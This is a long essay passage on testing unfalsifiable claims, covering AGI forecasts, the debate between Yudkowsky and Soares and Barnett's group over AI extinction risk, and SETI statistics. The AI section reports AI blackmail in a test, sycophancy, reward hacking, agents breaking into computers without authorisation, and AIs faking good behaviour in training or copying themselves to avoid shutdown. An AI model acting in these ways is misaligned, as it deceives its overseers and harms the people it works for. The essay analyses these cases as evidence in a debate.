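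For example, a healer whose treatment fails a clinical trial might say that statistics can't capture what happens to an individual patient. This is an immunizing strategy, because he could drop the argument without changing his theory of healing. Freud's idea that patients resist painful truths about themselves is a defence mechanism, because it is part of psychoanalysis and lets an analyst treat a patient's objections as further evidence for the analysis.

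Another strategy is to switch between versions of a claim. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this the "motte and bailey" after a type of medieval castle. The bailey was open land that was pleasant to live on but hard to defend, and the motte was a safe but uncomfortable tower. An astrologer who promises a client money in March might tell a sceptic that astrology is only a symbolic language for thinking about one's life, then go back to making promises once the sceptic has left.

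Bayes's rule shows how much a retreat of this kind lowers the probability of the original claim. Suppose that before any test of Sagan's dragon, you generously assign a probability of 0.1 to a dragon that leaves footprints, 0.4 to an undetectable dragon, and 0.5 to no dragon. You spread flour on the floor and no footprints appear. That rules out the first dragon, and the other probabilities rise in proportion, to 0.44 for the undetectable dragon and 0.56 for no dragon. The total probability that there is a dragon has therefore fallen from 0.5 to 0.44.

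The owner can now say that his dragon floats, and the test hasn't made that version less probable. Its odds against there being no dragon are still 4 to 5, as they were before the flour. But the probability that there is a dragon of any kind has fallen from 0.5 to 0.44, and changing the description doesn't raise it again. If the owner had always been certain that the dragon left footprints, the probability would have fallen much further.

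Conspiracy theorists often explain away missing evidence by saying that the conspirators hid it. Some philosophers reply that this isn't enough to dismiss a theory, because real conspirators do hide evidence, and that people should judge each theory on its merits. A good cover-up would indeed leave investigators with little to find, but they would also find nothing if there had been no conspiracy. Someone who would treat an incriminating memo as evidence of a conspiracy can't also treat the failure to find one as evidence of it.

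## Whether claims about AGI can be tested

Critics call two claims about AI unfalsifiable. The first is that someone will build AGI or superintelligence, and the second is that a superintelligence would destroy humanity. A person can believe the first and reject the second, and the two are not equally hard to test.

### Two hypotheses about the year 2100

The 2016 seminar in Gothenburg covered both claims, but Häggström thought his colleagues were arguing like "vulgopopperians" about the first. He later wrote down the two hypotheses he took to be in dispute. H1 is that superintelligence is hard, so human technology won't be able to produce it by 2100 except by extreme luck. H2 is that it is relatively easy, so human technology will be able to produce it by 2100 if nothing hampers progress. He admitted that the wording was a little vague and asked readers to suppose that exactly one of the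 two is true.

Häggström thinks that neither hypothesis deserves a head start. He imagined a critic who dislikes H1 as much as Lappin and Dubhashi disliked H2. This critic says that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a definite obstacle, such as a proof that the only way to find a design is to search blindly through an astronomical number of possibilities. The critic adds that we must accept H2 until someone produces the obstacle, and that any argument for H1 shows only that H1 is logically possible. Häggström thinks this view is just as arbitrary as demanding a working superintelligence before taking H2 seriously.

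An appeal to the burden of proof can't settle the question, because each side can place the burden on the other. This symmetry doesn't show that H1 and H2 are equally probable. Someone might favour H1 because many predicted technologies have arrived late or never, and evidence could strengthen or weaken that reason.

The deadline also means that either side can be proved wrong. If someone builds a superintelligence before the end of 2100, the prediction "Someone will build a superintelligence by 2100" will come true that day, and "Nobody will" will turn out false. Otherwise the question will stay open until the year ends, and in 2101 everyone should know who was right.

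H1 and H2 are harder to test than these two forecasts because they are about what technology could do rather than what people will do. If someone builds a superintelligence in 2090, a supporter of H1 can attribute it to extreme luck. If nobody has built one by 2100, a supporter of H2 can say that a war or a ban hampered progress.

*AI Dangers* (Dubhashi and Lappin, 2017) doesn't mention falsifiability in its reply to people such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected superintelligence because computer chips had been improving exponentially. It argues that this growth will run into physical limits and that faster chips don't guarantee similar growth in intelligence. It adds that AI's recent successes had come in narrow tasks such as recognising images, mostly where programs could learn from large collections of labelled examples, but that most of the world's data has no labels. Dubhashi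 and Lappin also doubted that copying the brain would work, because scientists still understood little about the nematode worm's simple brain, even though they had essentially finished mapping the connections in its nervous system by 2006.

They concluded that much of the argument for danger rests on "mere logical possibility". Before responding to a threat, they wrote, people need a good estimate of the risk and a good understanding of its causes. They thought scientists had both for climate change and gene editing but neither for superintelligence. Even so, they judged the probability of superintelligence to be "exceedingly small", at least in the foreseeable future.

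That judgment is hard to reconcile with their view that AI was too immature for credible risk assessment, because nobody can call a probability exceedingly small without estimating it. But in print, at least, they gave reasons for their doubts rather than treating superintelligence as impossible by default, and later events have tested some of those reasons. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, and a single model can now translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems. The lack of labels and the narrowness of AI have turned out to be smaller obstacles than they seemed in 2017. This shows that evidence about a claim with a deadline of 2100 can arrive long before then, though it doesn't prove H2.

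In a later exchange, Dubhashi compared the fear of superintelligence to the fear that CERN's particle collider would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström answered that physicists had given strong arguments that the collider was safe, and that nobody had done the same for AI. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had pointed out that cosmic rays strike dense stars with more energy than the collider's particles have. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, those stars would not have lasted as long as they have. Physicists could therefore use observations of stars to test the claim that the collider was safe before switching it on, but nobody has found such a convenient test for superintelligence.

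### Dates and definitions

"Someone will build AGI by the end of 2040" is falsifiable only if people can tell in 2041 whether it has happened. Defining AGI as a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks leaves open which people, which tasks and how many tasks count as "most". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A program that proved important theorems but couldn't run a shop might meet one definition and not the other.

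If AGI is loosely defined, neither side can be shown to be wrong, even when a forecast has a date. In 2041, a forecaster who had expected AGI by then could say that some impressive program is AGI, while a sceptic could deny that the same program qualifies.

Very demanding definitions cause a different problem. Suppose AGI means a machine that can do every intellectual task that people can do. Nobody could conclusively show that a machine meets this definition, because there would always be tasks nobody had tried. Nobody could refute an undated claim that such a machine will be built either, because showing that one machine fails at a task doesn't rule out a better machine later. "Every substance has a solvent", the sentence that caused trouble for the verificationists, has the same difficulty. Adding a date makes the claim about AGI falsifiable, because people could in principle find a task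 that each machine built by then can't do. Untried tasks would still prevent anyone from verifying it.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, has proposed roughly this kind of criterion. He suggests that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules and goals players have to work out for themselves. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

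Anyone who predicted in March that no model would reach 50% that year made a falsifiable prediction, and was wrong within six months. Even so, the prediction would have needed to specify the harness, which is the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the information the model works with. A forecast that no model would reach 90% would have been right or wrong depending on the harness.

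The ARC Prize Foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra is AGI. A test can be good at ruling AGI out without being able to show that it has arrived, so the foundation isn't necessarily changing its standard. A low score shows that the model can't do something people can, whereas a high score shows only that it doesn't have that particular weakness. By Chollet's criterion, the foundation is consistent as long as someone can produce another task that is easy for people and hard for Astra. If nobody could, continuing to deny that AGI had arrived would be an evasion.

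Metaculus, a forecasting website, makes claims about AGI testable by listing the tests in advance. For one of its questions about general AI, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person, and assemble a model car from instructions, among other things. Forecasters can settle such a question, but it may not be the one they care about, because a system could transform the economy without being able to assemble a model car.

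The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to make its forecasts easy to check. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive within a few years, with many numerical predictions. Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated from the measurable ones that progress had been about two thirds as fast as in the scenario. The group graded its own work, but the predictions are public, so anyone can grade them again.

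The shortfall counts against the scenario's dates more than against the claim that superintelligence will arrive, because slower progress could still produce it later. But each missed date should lower the probability of the undated claim a little, unless other evidence raises it again, as each failed search of the garden lowered the probability that the lost ring was there.

### What would refute a prediction of extinction

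The claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is falsifiable in the strict sense. If someone built a superintelligence and people were still alive centuries later, the claim would be false. This is the reverse of Hick's example of life after death, because people might be able to observe that the claim is false, but nobody would survive to confirm that it is true.

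People who call the claim unfalsifiable usually mean that nobody can check it in time. Barnett and colleagues call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences, not earlier systems. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they begin their essay by complaining that critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. Their obvious interest in the critics being wrong is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it doesn't make the arguments bad.

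According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI companies' present methods will produce AIs with preferences very unlike ours, and that these AIs, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of getting what they want. Before believing this, Barnett and colleagues want a theory supported by evidence from existing AI systems. They admit that it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence first.

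Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence of this kind in an online appendix, citing behaviour they say one would expect if AIs have "alien drives". For example, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test, xAI's Grok praised Hitler, and ChatGPT began flattering users heavily after an update. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, antisemitism and flattery are all very human, and that such behaviour is rare in chatbots.

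This is a fair objection to the word "alien", but their alternative, that AIs have human drives, is just as flexible. People blackmail and flatter, but they also keep promises and look after the sick, so it is hard to think of anything a chatbot might do that this theory would rule out. Which theory is right may not matter much for safety. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish aims could be a disaster too.

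The two sides also disagree about what friendly behaviour shows. Barnett and colleagues say that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies train chatbots until they sound friendly, so a friendly tone reveals little about the chatbots' goals. Barnett and colleagues compare this suspicion to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. They say the cookies might be poisoned, but nobody should think so without specific evidence of a plot.

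Both sides have a point. If training would make an AI sound friendly whatever its real aims were, friendly conversation is about equally likely under either theory, so it is hardly evidence for either. A colleague's cookies seem safe because we know a lot about colleagues, including that hardly any of them are poisoners. Nobody knows that much about superintelligences, so the comparison assumes part of what it is meant to show.

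But if Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail as evidence for their theory, they have to count its absence as evidence against the theory. Suppose their theory gives a 30% chance of a serious incident in any year and a rival theory gives 10%. An incident would multiply the odds in favour of their theory by 3. A year without one would be weaker evidence against it, multiplying the odds by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so five such years would slightly more than cancel one incident.

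Barnett and colleagues make two complaints that are hard to combine. They say that the theory predicts nothing about present AI systems, but also that it would "most naturally predict" plots, which users don't see. If the second complaint is right, the theory is testable and has done badly. They might answer that the theory used to make this prediction and its supporters have quietly dropped it. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of always finding afterwards that their views fit the new evidence. In that case, dropping the prediction should have lowered the theory's probability, as dropping the footprints did for Sagan's dragon. However, to show that the prediction was dropped, they would need to quote predictions that Yudkowsky or Soares made before language models existed, and the essay quotes none.

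In 2026, AI agents from more than one company took serious actions that nobody had authorised, including breaking into other organisations' computers. Whether these incidents support one theory over another depends on what each had predicted beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to pursue aims their makers didn't intend. But Barnett and colleagues had also listed reward hacking, in which an AI finds an unintended way to score well, among the plausible risks, so an agent that breaks rules to get a better score fits both views. Yudkowsky and Soares's view would have clearer support if an agent broke rules for a purpose unlike anything in its training.

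### The parts that people can test sooner

Some premises behind the prediction of extinction are easier to test than the prediction itself, such as the premise that people won't get the AI they try to train. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for having surviving descendants but left us with a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think this is a bad comparison. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. AI companies train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every number inside a model to bring its answers closer to the desired ones. Barnett and colleagues think this is more like raising a child, and point out that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

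One forum reader replied that fine control doesn't solve the problem, because many different sets of values would produce the same good behaviour in training. For example, a model whose goal is to help people and a model whose goal is to get high marks may give identical answers until it becomes possible to get high marks without helping anyone. Researchers can build small models and see how they behave in new situations. Both sides could first predict how often a model's good behaviour will carry over.

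Such experiments help only if the results apply to superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they do. Engineers can correct a weak AI that misbehaves, but not after an AI has killed them, so a method for controlling superintelligence has to work the first time, however well it worked on weaker systems. Barnett and colleagues reply that AIs won't go from helpless to unstoppable overnight. They compare AIs at the stages in between to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. During those stages, engineers could find faults and correct them. Gradual progress would give people more chances to learn, but there would still be a first time that an AI could succeed in taking over, and an AI that behaved well only because it couldn't succeed would have passed every earlier test.

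Supporters of the prediction often describe many ways a disaster could happen. Refuting one of them lowers the probability of disaster, although critics complain that it makes no difference. Aeroplanes can also crash in many ways, and nobody calls aviation safety unfalsifiable. Suppose there are five independent routes to disaster, each with a probability of 10%. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If someone shows that one route is impossible, the chance falls to 34%, and critics could refute all five. Their complaint would be justified only if supporters added a new route whenever one was refuted.

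### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky has answered demands for earlier predictions by saying that the end of a process can be easier to predict than its steps. People who share his view often use chess as an example. A person playing against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can't predict its moves but can be almost certain of losing. Radioactive decay is similar. Nobody can say when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is 1/2⁶⁰, less than one in a billion billion.

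In each of these examples, people can know how something will end without knowing how it will get there, but their confidence comes from what they have already seen. Stockfish has a long record of beating people. Physicists have watched huge numbers of atoms decay, and the theory that predicts an atom won't last an hour also predicts that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute. Similarly, climate scientists can't forecast next month's weather, but they forecast the climate for 2040 as well as for 2100. So a theory that predicts the end usually also predicts something about the middle, even if only averages.

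Barnett has also objected that the chess example assumes its conclusion. It treats humanity and AI as two players in a game that only one can win, and assumes that the AI wants to win. Even if those assumptions are right, the AI might win by getting more resources than people have, without killing them.

Another reply is that logical arguments count as evidence too. Some readers of the essay by Barnett and colleagues thought it wrongly dismissed reasoning not based on experiments. One argued that dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable. The reader said that if a person can already think of a way for an AI to fake good behaviour during training, future AIs might use it even though present ones can't.

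That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but not to be nearly certain of it. If an argument has ten independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. The conclusion might be true anyway, but the argument alone can't justify a probability of 99%. Some people who fear superintelligence say only that the risk is at least 5%, or that nobody knows, and those claims need much less support.

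### Whether falsifiability depends on the rival

*OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a LessWrong post, suggests that an AI company could publicly stake its reputation on a testable claim about controlling its own AI. If the company failed, people would notice the danger, and if it succeeded, that would be real evidence that extreme precautions aren't necessary. The author didn't know what the claim should be. Testing it would have to reveal something important about the risk, but a company would also have to be willing to make the claim, and companies have little to gain from such a bet.

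A commenter who writes as 1a3orn replied that people who expect AI to kill everyone could make surprising predictions themselves, without waiting for OpenAI. If someone says that an asteroid will hit the Earth, we expect them to say where it will appear in the sky before then. 1a3orn was especially critical of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. By 1a3orn's account, MIRI based its estimate of a more than 99% chance of doom on a deep understanding of intelligence, but this understanding led to no unusual predictions about anything that would happen earlier.

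Another commenter, apparently Kokotajlo, answered with the example of a dog in a burning room. People who think the dog will die predict that the fire will grow and the room will get hotter. This can prove them right against someone who says the fire will go out, but not yet against someone who agrees that it will grow and thinks the dog will somehow survive. The commenter concluded that a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival, and that two theories that predict the same things are equally unfalsifiable.

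Kokotajlo defended this view in a later discussion with Barnett. He said it was wrong to call MIRI's theories unfalsifiable, and that the problem was that these theories and rival ones make the same predictions until it is too late. Someone objected that falsifiability isn't symmetrical, because "Jesus will come again" can't be falsified but its denial can. Kokotajlo replied that each day on which Jesus doesn't come is slight evidence that he never will.

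Kokotajlo and the objector used "falsifiable" in different senses. The objector is right in Popper's sense, because these claims have the same form as the two claims about swans. Kokotajlo was describing observational equivalence, which is symmetrical by definition because it means that two theories make the same predictions. It is clearer to use a separate term for each sense.

Kokotajlo's point is more useful for the dispute about extinction. "If anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die" and "If anyone builds a superintelligence, some people will survive" are both falsifiable, because each would be false if the other outcome occurred. Until someone builds one, the two claims may be equally hard to test. If so, Barnett can't reject the first merely because nobody can test it yet.

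Barnett also has an argument that doesn't depend on testability. He gives disaster a low prior probability because people have a good record with new technologies, and he thinks vague theoretical arguments shouldn't persuade anyone to expect one. His opponents can dispute that prior because earlier technologies weren't more intelligent than their inventors.

1a3orn's complaint about MIRI's confidence is harder to answer. If two theories have made the same predictions so far, the evidence hasn't favoured either, and anyone who gives one of them a 99% probability needs another reason. One critic added that MIRI's researchers seem to have become more confident over the years. If they did so because of something they observed, their theory was testable. A defender replied that people can learn by reasoning alone, as a mathematician does when proving a theorem. This is possible, but outsiders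 would then need to see that reasoning.

The commenter in the earlier exchange also listed predictions that had held up. About a decade before, people worried about AI had said that AGI would arrive within our lifetimes and that AI research wouldn't go through another slump. Others replied that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted AGI in the 1990s, and that MIRI had expected clever algorithms to matter more than computing power. The commenter answered that better algorithms had produced about half of the progress. These successes are better evidence that AGI is coming than that it will kill everyone, since Kurzweil, an optimist, made some of the same predictions.

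### What could narrow the disagreement

If nobody can safely test the claim on a real superintelligence, people might test it on a model, meaning a simplified mathematical description or a simulation. In *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson consider the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but work out which properties a model must have to be informative about one particular argument for the hypothesis.

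A simulation that gives an AI only ten possible moves can't show whether a powerful AI would find a dangerous move that nobody had thought of. Kovařík and his colleagues argue that none of the properties on their list is redundant. But each one seems to make a model considerably more complicated, so a model with all of them might be too complicated to analyse. They therefore raise the possibility that current scientific methods can't detect the danger even if it exists. If they are right, the lack of a convincing model is not a reason to feel either safe or alarmed.

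The Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagree about AI risk what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together, between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments), put it at 0.12%.

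The two groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups' forecasts by only about one percentage point. Weeks of discussion didn't bring the groups much closer either.

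The arithmetic of odds helps explain this. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 830. Suppose everyone agrees that some discovery would be ten times as likely if AI were going to cause a catastrophe than if it were not. After the discovery, the worried group should raise its estimate to 71% and the sceptics should raise theirs to only 1.2%, so the gap would grow from about 20 percentage points to 70. Equally strong evidence against a catastrophe would lower the worried group's estimate to 2.4% and nearly close the gap.

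As with the lost ring, each group should expect its probability to stay the same on average. If both groups also agree on how likely each answer is, the expected gap between their probabilities stays the same too. They can expect a near-term question to bring them closer together only if they disagree about what the answer will be. This is a quantitative version of Kokotajlo's point about rivals that make the same predictions.

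The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would have severe consequences such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. This question covered more kinds of harm than the one about 2100, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that many of the sceptics had more doubt that a disaster could happen soon than that one could happen at all.

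People might instead trust whichever side has forecast better in the past. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a separate tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The questions covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so a good overall score might be weak evidence of good judgment about AI. Even a perfect record over three years would be limited evidence that someone's forecasts for 2100 are accurate, because a person who correctly predicts next year's benchmark scores can still be wrong about what a superintelligence would do.

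## Whether claims about extraterrestrials can be tested

People who argue about aliens often confuse four claims: that life exists somewhere beyond the Earth, that technological civilisations exist there, that we will make contact with one, and that visitors are already here. Visitors would have to come from a civilisation, which would have to start with living things, so life elsewhere is at least as probable as visitors. Someone can reject every flying saucer report and still expect microbes on a distant planet.

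A living cell or a fossil from another world would establish the first claim, if biologists could rule out contamination from Earth. Nobody can examine every planet, so no search could refute it. But a long run of lifeless planets would make it less probable, as would a discovery that life can start only through an extremely unlikely chemical accident.

An unmistakably artificial radio signal would show that a civilisation existed when the signal was sent. Searches that find no signal are some evidence against such civilisations, and in 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that we hardly need to search. He reasoned that a species spreading from star to star could cross the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age, so if such species existed, they would be here. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, reply that this assumes visitors would settle permanently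 and leave obvious traces. People can fly almost anywhere on Earth within days, yet most places on its surface show no obvious sign of them.

The claim "We will make contact" is unfalsifiable unless it includes a date, after which anyone can check it. The dated claim could be false even in a galaxy with many civilisations. If one 5,000 light years away answered a message we sent today, its answer would not arrive for 10,000 years.

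The claim that extraterrestrials are visiting Earth now should be the easiest to test, because it specifies a place and a time. A craft or a body that many laboratories could examine would establish it. Investigators can also find evidence against it by tracing particular reports to ordinary objects such as balloons.

### What scientists expect

Most scientists who study the question accept the first claim, although nobody has verified it. For *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life* (2025), Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues emailed researchers in early 2024 and received answers from 521 astrobiologists and 534 other scientists. According to Durham University, where Peter Vickers works, 86.6% of the astrobiologists agreed that at least basic life probably exists elsewhere. Agreement was about 67% for complex life and about 58% for intelligent life.

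Scientists who find alien life plausible may have been more eager to answer the email. Their opinion is also only as good as their reasons, which are indirect, such as the huge number of planets. But these scientists evidently don't think a claim is false just because no search could refute it.

Astrobiologists aren't easily persuaded by particular discoveries. In 2025 astronomers announced possible signs of life in the atmosphere of the planet K2-18b. Vickers and his colleagues then polled nearly 500 astrobiologists, and *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life?* (2026) reports that fewer than 7% believed scientists had found such signs there. An observation can establish an existential claim only if people agree on what they have observed. A gas that microbes make on Earth may have another source on a poorly understood planet, which is another example of Duhem's problem.

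### Crichton's objection

The novelist Michael Crichton's complaint about the Drake equation comes from a lecture at the California Institute of Technology. Crichton (2003), in *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, was mainly attacking climate science, but he began with the equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake had devised for a conference about four decades earlier. Crichton wrote it as:

N = N\* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × fL

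The result, N, is the number of civilisations now communicating. N\* is the number of stars in the Milky Way, fp is the fraction of them with planets, and ne is the number of planets per star that could support life. The next three factors are the fractions of planets on which life evolves, intelligence evolves and a civilisation communicates. The last factor, fL, is the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which a civilisation communicates.

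Suppose there are 100 billion stars, all with planets, one star in ten has a planet that could support life, and fL is one in a million. If fl, fi and fc are each 0.1, the equation gives ten civilisations. If they are each 0.001, it gives one civilisation for every 100,000 galaxies like ours. Crichton said that nobody can know any of the factors and called the equation meaningless. He defined faith as firm belief in something without proof, and concluded that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is "unquestionably a religion".

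He was too quick to say that nobody can know any of the factors. Astronomers have since found thousands of planets around other stars and used them to estimate how common rocky, temperate ones are. He was right about the later factors, which are still guesses. But an equation can have meaning even when its factors are unknown. A family can know that the cost of a holiday is the price of the flights plus the price of the hotel before looking up either.

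SETI doesn't depend on the Drake equation. An astronomer can point a telescope at a star whether N is ten or zero, and can search for a civilization without firmly believing that one is there.

Defenders of SETI also answer Crichton with his own standard. He said that science creates testable hypotheses, and every search tests the hypothesis "There are no other civilisations", which a single signal would refute. Crichton also complained that forty years of searching had found nothing, which counts against extraterrestrials only if the searches could have found them. This reply supports treating SETI as science, but it doesn't make extraterrestrials any more probable.

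### The end of NASA's search

NASA began a large radio search for extraterrestrials in October 1992. A year later Congress cancelled it at the urging of Richard Bryan, a senator from Nevada. Bryan complained that the government had spent millions of dollars without finding a single Martian, not that the search was untestable. He treated the search as a failure after one year, though NASA had planned for it to last ten.

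The SETI Institute in California continued part of the project with private donations. In 2015 the investor Yuri Milner promised $100 million for a ten-year search called Breakthrough Listen. NASA returned to the subject gradually. In 2018 it held a workshop on technosignatures (detectable signs of technology), and in 2020 it gave a grant to researchers studying how to recognise solar panels or industrial pollution on distant planets.

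### How much astronomers have searched

To assess how strong the silence so far is as evidence, Wright and colleagues calculated how much of the possible search space radio astronomers had covered. A radio telescope can miss a signal because it points the wrong way, listens at the wrong frequency or time, or isn't sensitive enough. Wright and colleagues treated these and other properties of a signal as the eight dimensions of a "haystack". They included signals as strong as the beam of the former Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, out to about 33,000 light years, at frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz, and repeating at least once a year.

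Together, the searches they counted had covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of this haystack. If the haystack were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have examined about 8,000 litres, which is more than a large hot tub holds but less than a small swimming pool. If a single signal were equally likely to be anywhere in the haystack, they would have had six chances in a billion billion of finding it, so their failure to find it is almost no evidence that it isn't there.

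The figure depends a lot on how one defines the space to be searched. The astronomer Jill Tarter and her colleagues had earlier compared the searching done by then to a single glass of water from the ocean. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) gives the range behind her estimate, from less than a tenth of a millilitre to 2,100 litres, depending on whether transmitters last for a hundred years or for billions.

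*Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) raises the more serious objection that the fraction ignores how likely a signal is to be in each part of the haystack. If astronomers have searched the stars and frequencies where a signal is more likely, they have learned more than the tiny fraction suggests. But nobody knows where aliens would broadcast, so it is hard to say how much more.

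Failed searches can rule out more specific claims. Breakthrough Listen observed 692 stars and found none with a continuous, very strong signal in the band it examined. But Wright and colleagues estimate that one-megawatt transmitters broadcasting in every direction could be spread through space about a light year apart without that search finding any. Other astronomers checked 100,000 galaxies for waste heat and found none where a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight.

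Wright and colleagues defend the value of that result, even though few people expected such a civilisation. They argue that searches usually start with weak limits and improve them. They compare the result with an early experiment on neutrinos from the Sun, which was much too insensitive to detect the expected number. A reviewer of that experiment joked that one wouldn't publish a paper about standing on a mountain, reaching for the Moon and concluding that it was more than eight feet away. Wright and colleagues reply that people who first found the Moon to be out of reach had learned something.

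### What forty lifeless planets would show

Limits on life are easier to calculate, because one can count planets. Suppose that astronomers examine 40 planets perfectly and find no life on any. If a share f of such planets have life, each planet has a probability of 1 − f of being lifeless, and the chance that all 40 are lifeless is (1 − f)⁴⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

(1 − f)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.07

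If more than about 7% of such planets had life, the chance of finding none would have been less than 5%. The probability that the share is below 7% also depends on what one thought beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

In *What if we find nothing?*, Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025) tried five priors, from very optimistic to very pessimistic. They found that the choice of prior makes little difference after 20 to 50 perfect observations. Under their stricter 99.9% standard, finding no life on 40 planets would show that fewer than about 20% of planets have life, and finding none on 80 would lower that limit to about 10%.

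The proposed telescopes might not examine that many planets. The smaller design of the Large Interferometer for Exoplanets would study about six planets resembling Earth. If it found no life on them, we could say only that fewer than 57% of such planets have life. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory could look for oxygen on about 20 planets, and finding none would set an upper limit of 23%.

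Errors in judging whether planets have life would do more damage than having too few planets to examine. If astronomers had to assume that one in five of the planets they call lifeless actually has life, their best estimate of the share with life could never fall below 20%, however many planets they examined. But if half the planets turned out to be of the wrong type, they could compensate by examining twice as many.

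Microbes deep underground might never change a planet's atmosphere, so Angerhausen and colleagues think "What fraction of planets have life?" is a badly posed question to investigate with a telescope. Astronomers could instead ask how many planets of a certain size and temperature have both methane and oxygen above a set level. They could answer that with more confidence, but they would learn less about life in general. The calculation also assumes that the planets are independent. In *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2020) consider how the results change if life can spread between neighbouring stars.

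No such survey could bring the limit to zero. If the galaxy has ten billion planets of the relevant kind, a limit of 7% still allows 700 million with life.

### Extraterrestrials who hide

The calculations above assume that there is something to detect. In 1973 the astronomer John Ball suggested the zoo hypothesis, that extraterrestrials know about us and deliberately leave us alone, much as people leave animals undisturbed in a nature reserve. Ball said it predicts that we will never find them, because they don't want us to and have the technology to prevent it.

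If the aliens hide perfectly, the zoo hypothesis predicts the same observations as an empty galaxy. A stray broadcast from another star would refute both the perfect hiding and the empty galaxy. More silence is evidence only against civilisations that broadcast, so people who remain sure that civilisations exist will have to suppose that more of them are hiding. The owner of Sagan's invisible dragon makes the same kind of move when a visitor suggests spreading flour to catch its footprints and the owner replies that the dragon floats.

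We can still ask how probable the zoo hypothesis is. If there are 100 civilisations and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them do is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A defender might say that one powerful civilisation forces the others to keep quiet, which avoids the coincidence but adds an assumption. There is also less need for the hypothesis if astronomers have examined only a tiny fraction of the search space, comparable to a hot tub's worth of the ocean, because they could easily have missed civilisations that aren't hiding.

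Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, defends the claim that an extraterrestrial civilisation is active on Earth today. He thinks academics treat this idea as taboo for bad reasons. One is that nobody would travel so far only to hide from us, and he replies that this overlooks many possible motives and means. He may be right that we can't predict what aliens would want, but if they might want anything, the hypothesis predicts no particular observation.

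### Visitors and secrecy

Some claims about extraterrestrial visitors are easy to check. In November 1963 a radio station in Rio de Janeiro reported that a huge metal sphere had fallen at Conde, in the state of Bahia, with a body inside. Journalists went there and found no sphere, according to Diario Libre's *Estados Unidos desclasifica nuevos casos Ovnis* (2026), which draws on newly released American files. The United States embassy reported that someone in Rio had apparently made the story up.

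A claim that the evidence is in a secret government store is harder to check. The magazine *Skeptic* published an exchange on this subject in 2026. Michael Shermer, its publisher, had reviewed *The Age of Disclosure*, a documentary in which former officials say that the United States has recovered alien craft. Shermer asked to see one of the craft. He also argued that if pilots meet these objects almost daily, as one pilot said, passengers with smartphones should have taken thousands of clear pictures.

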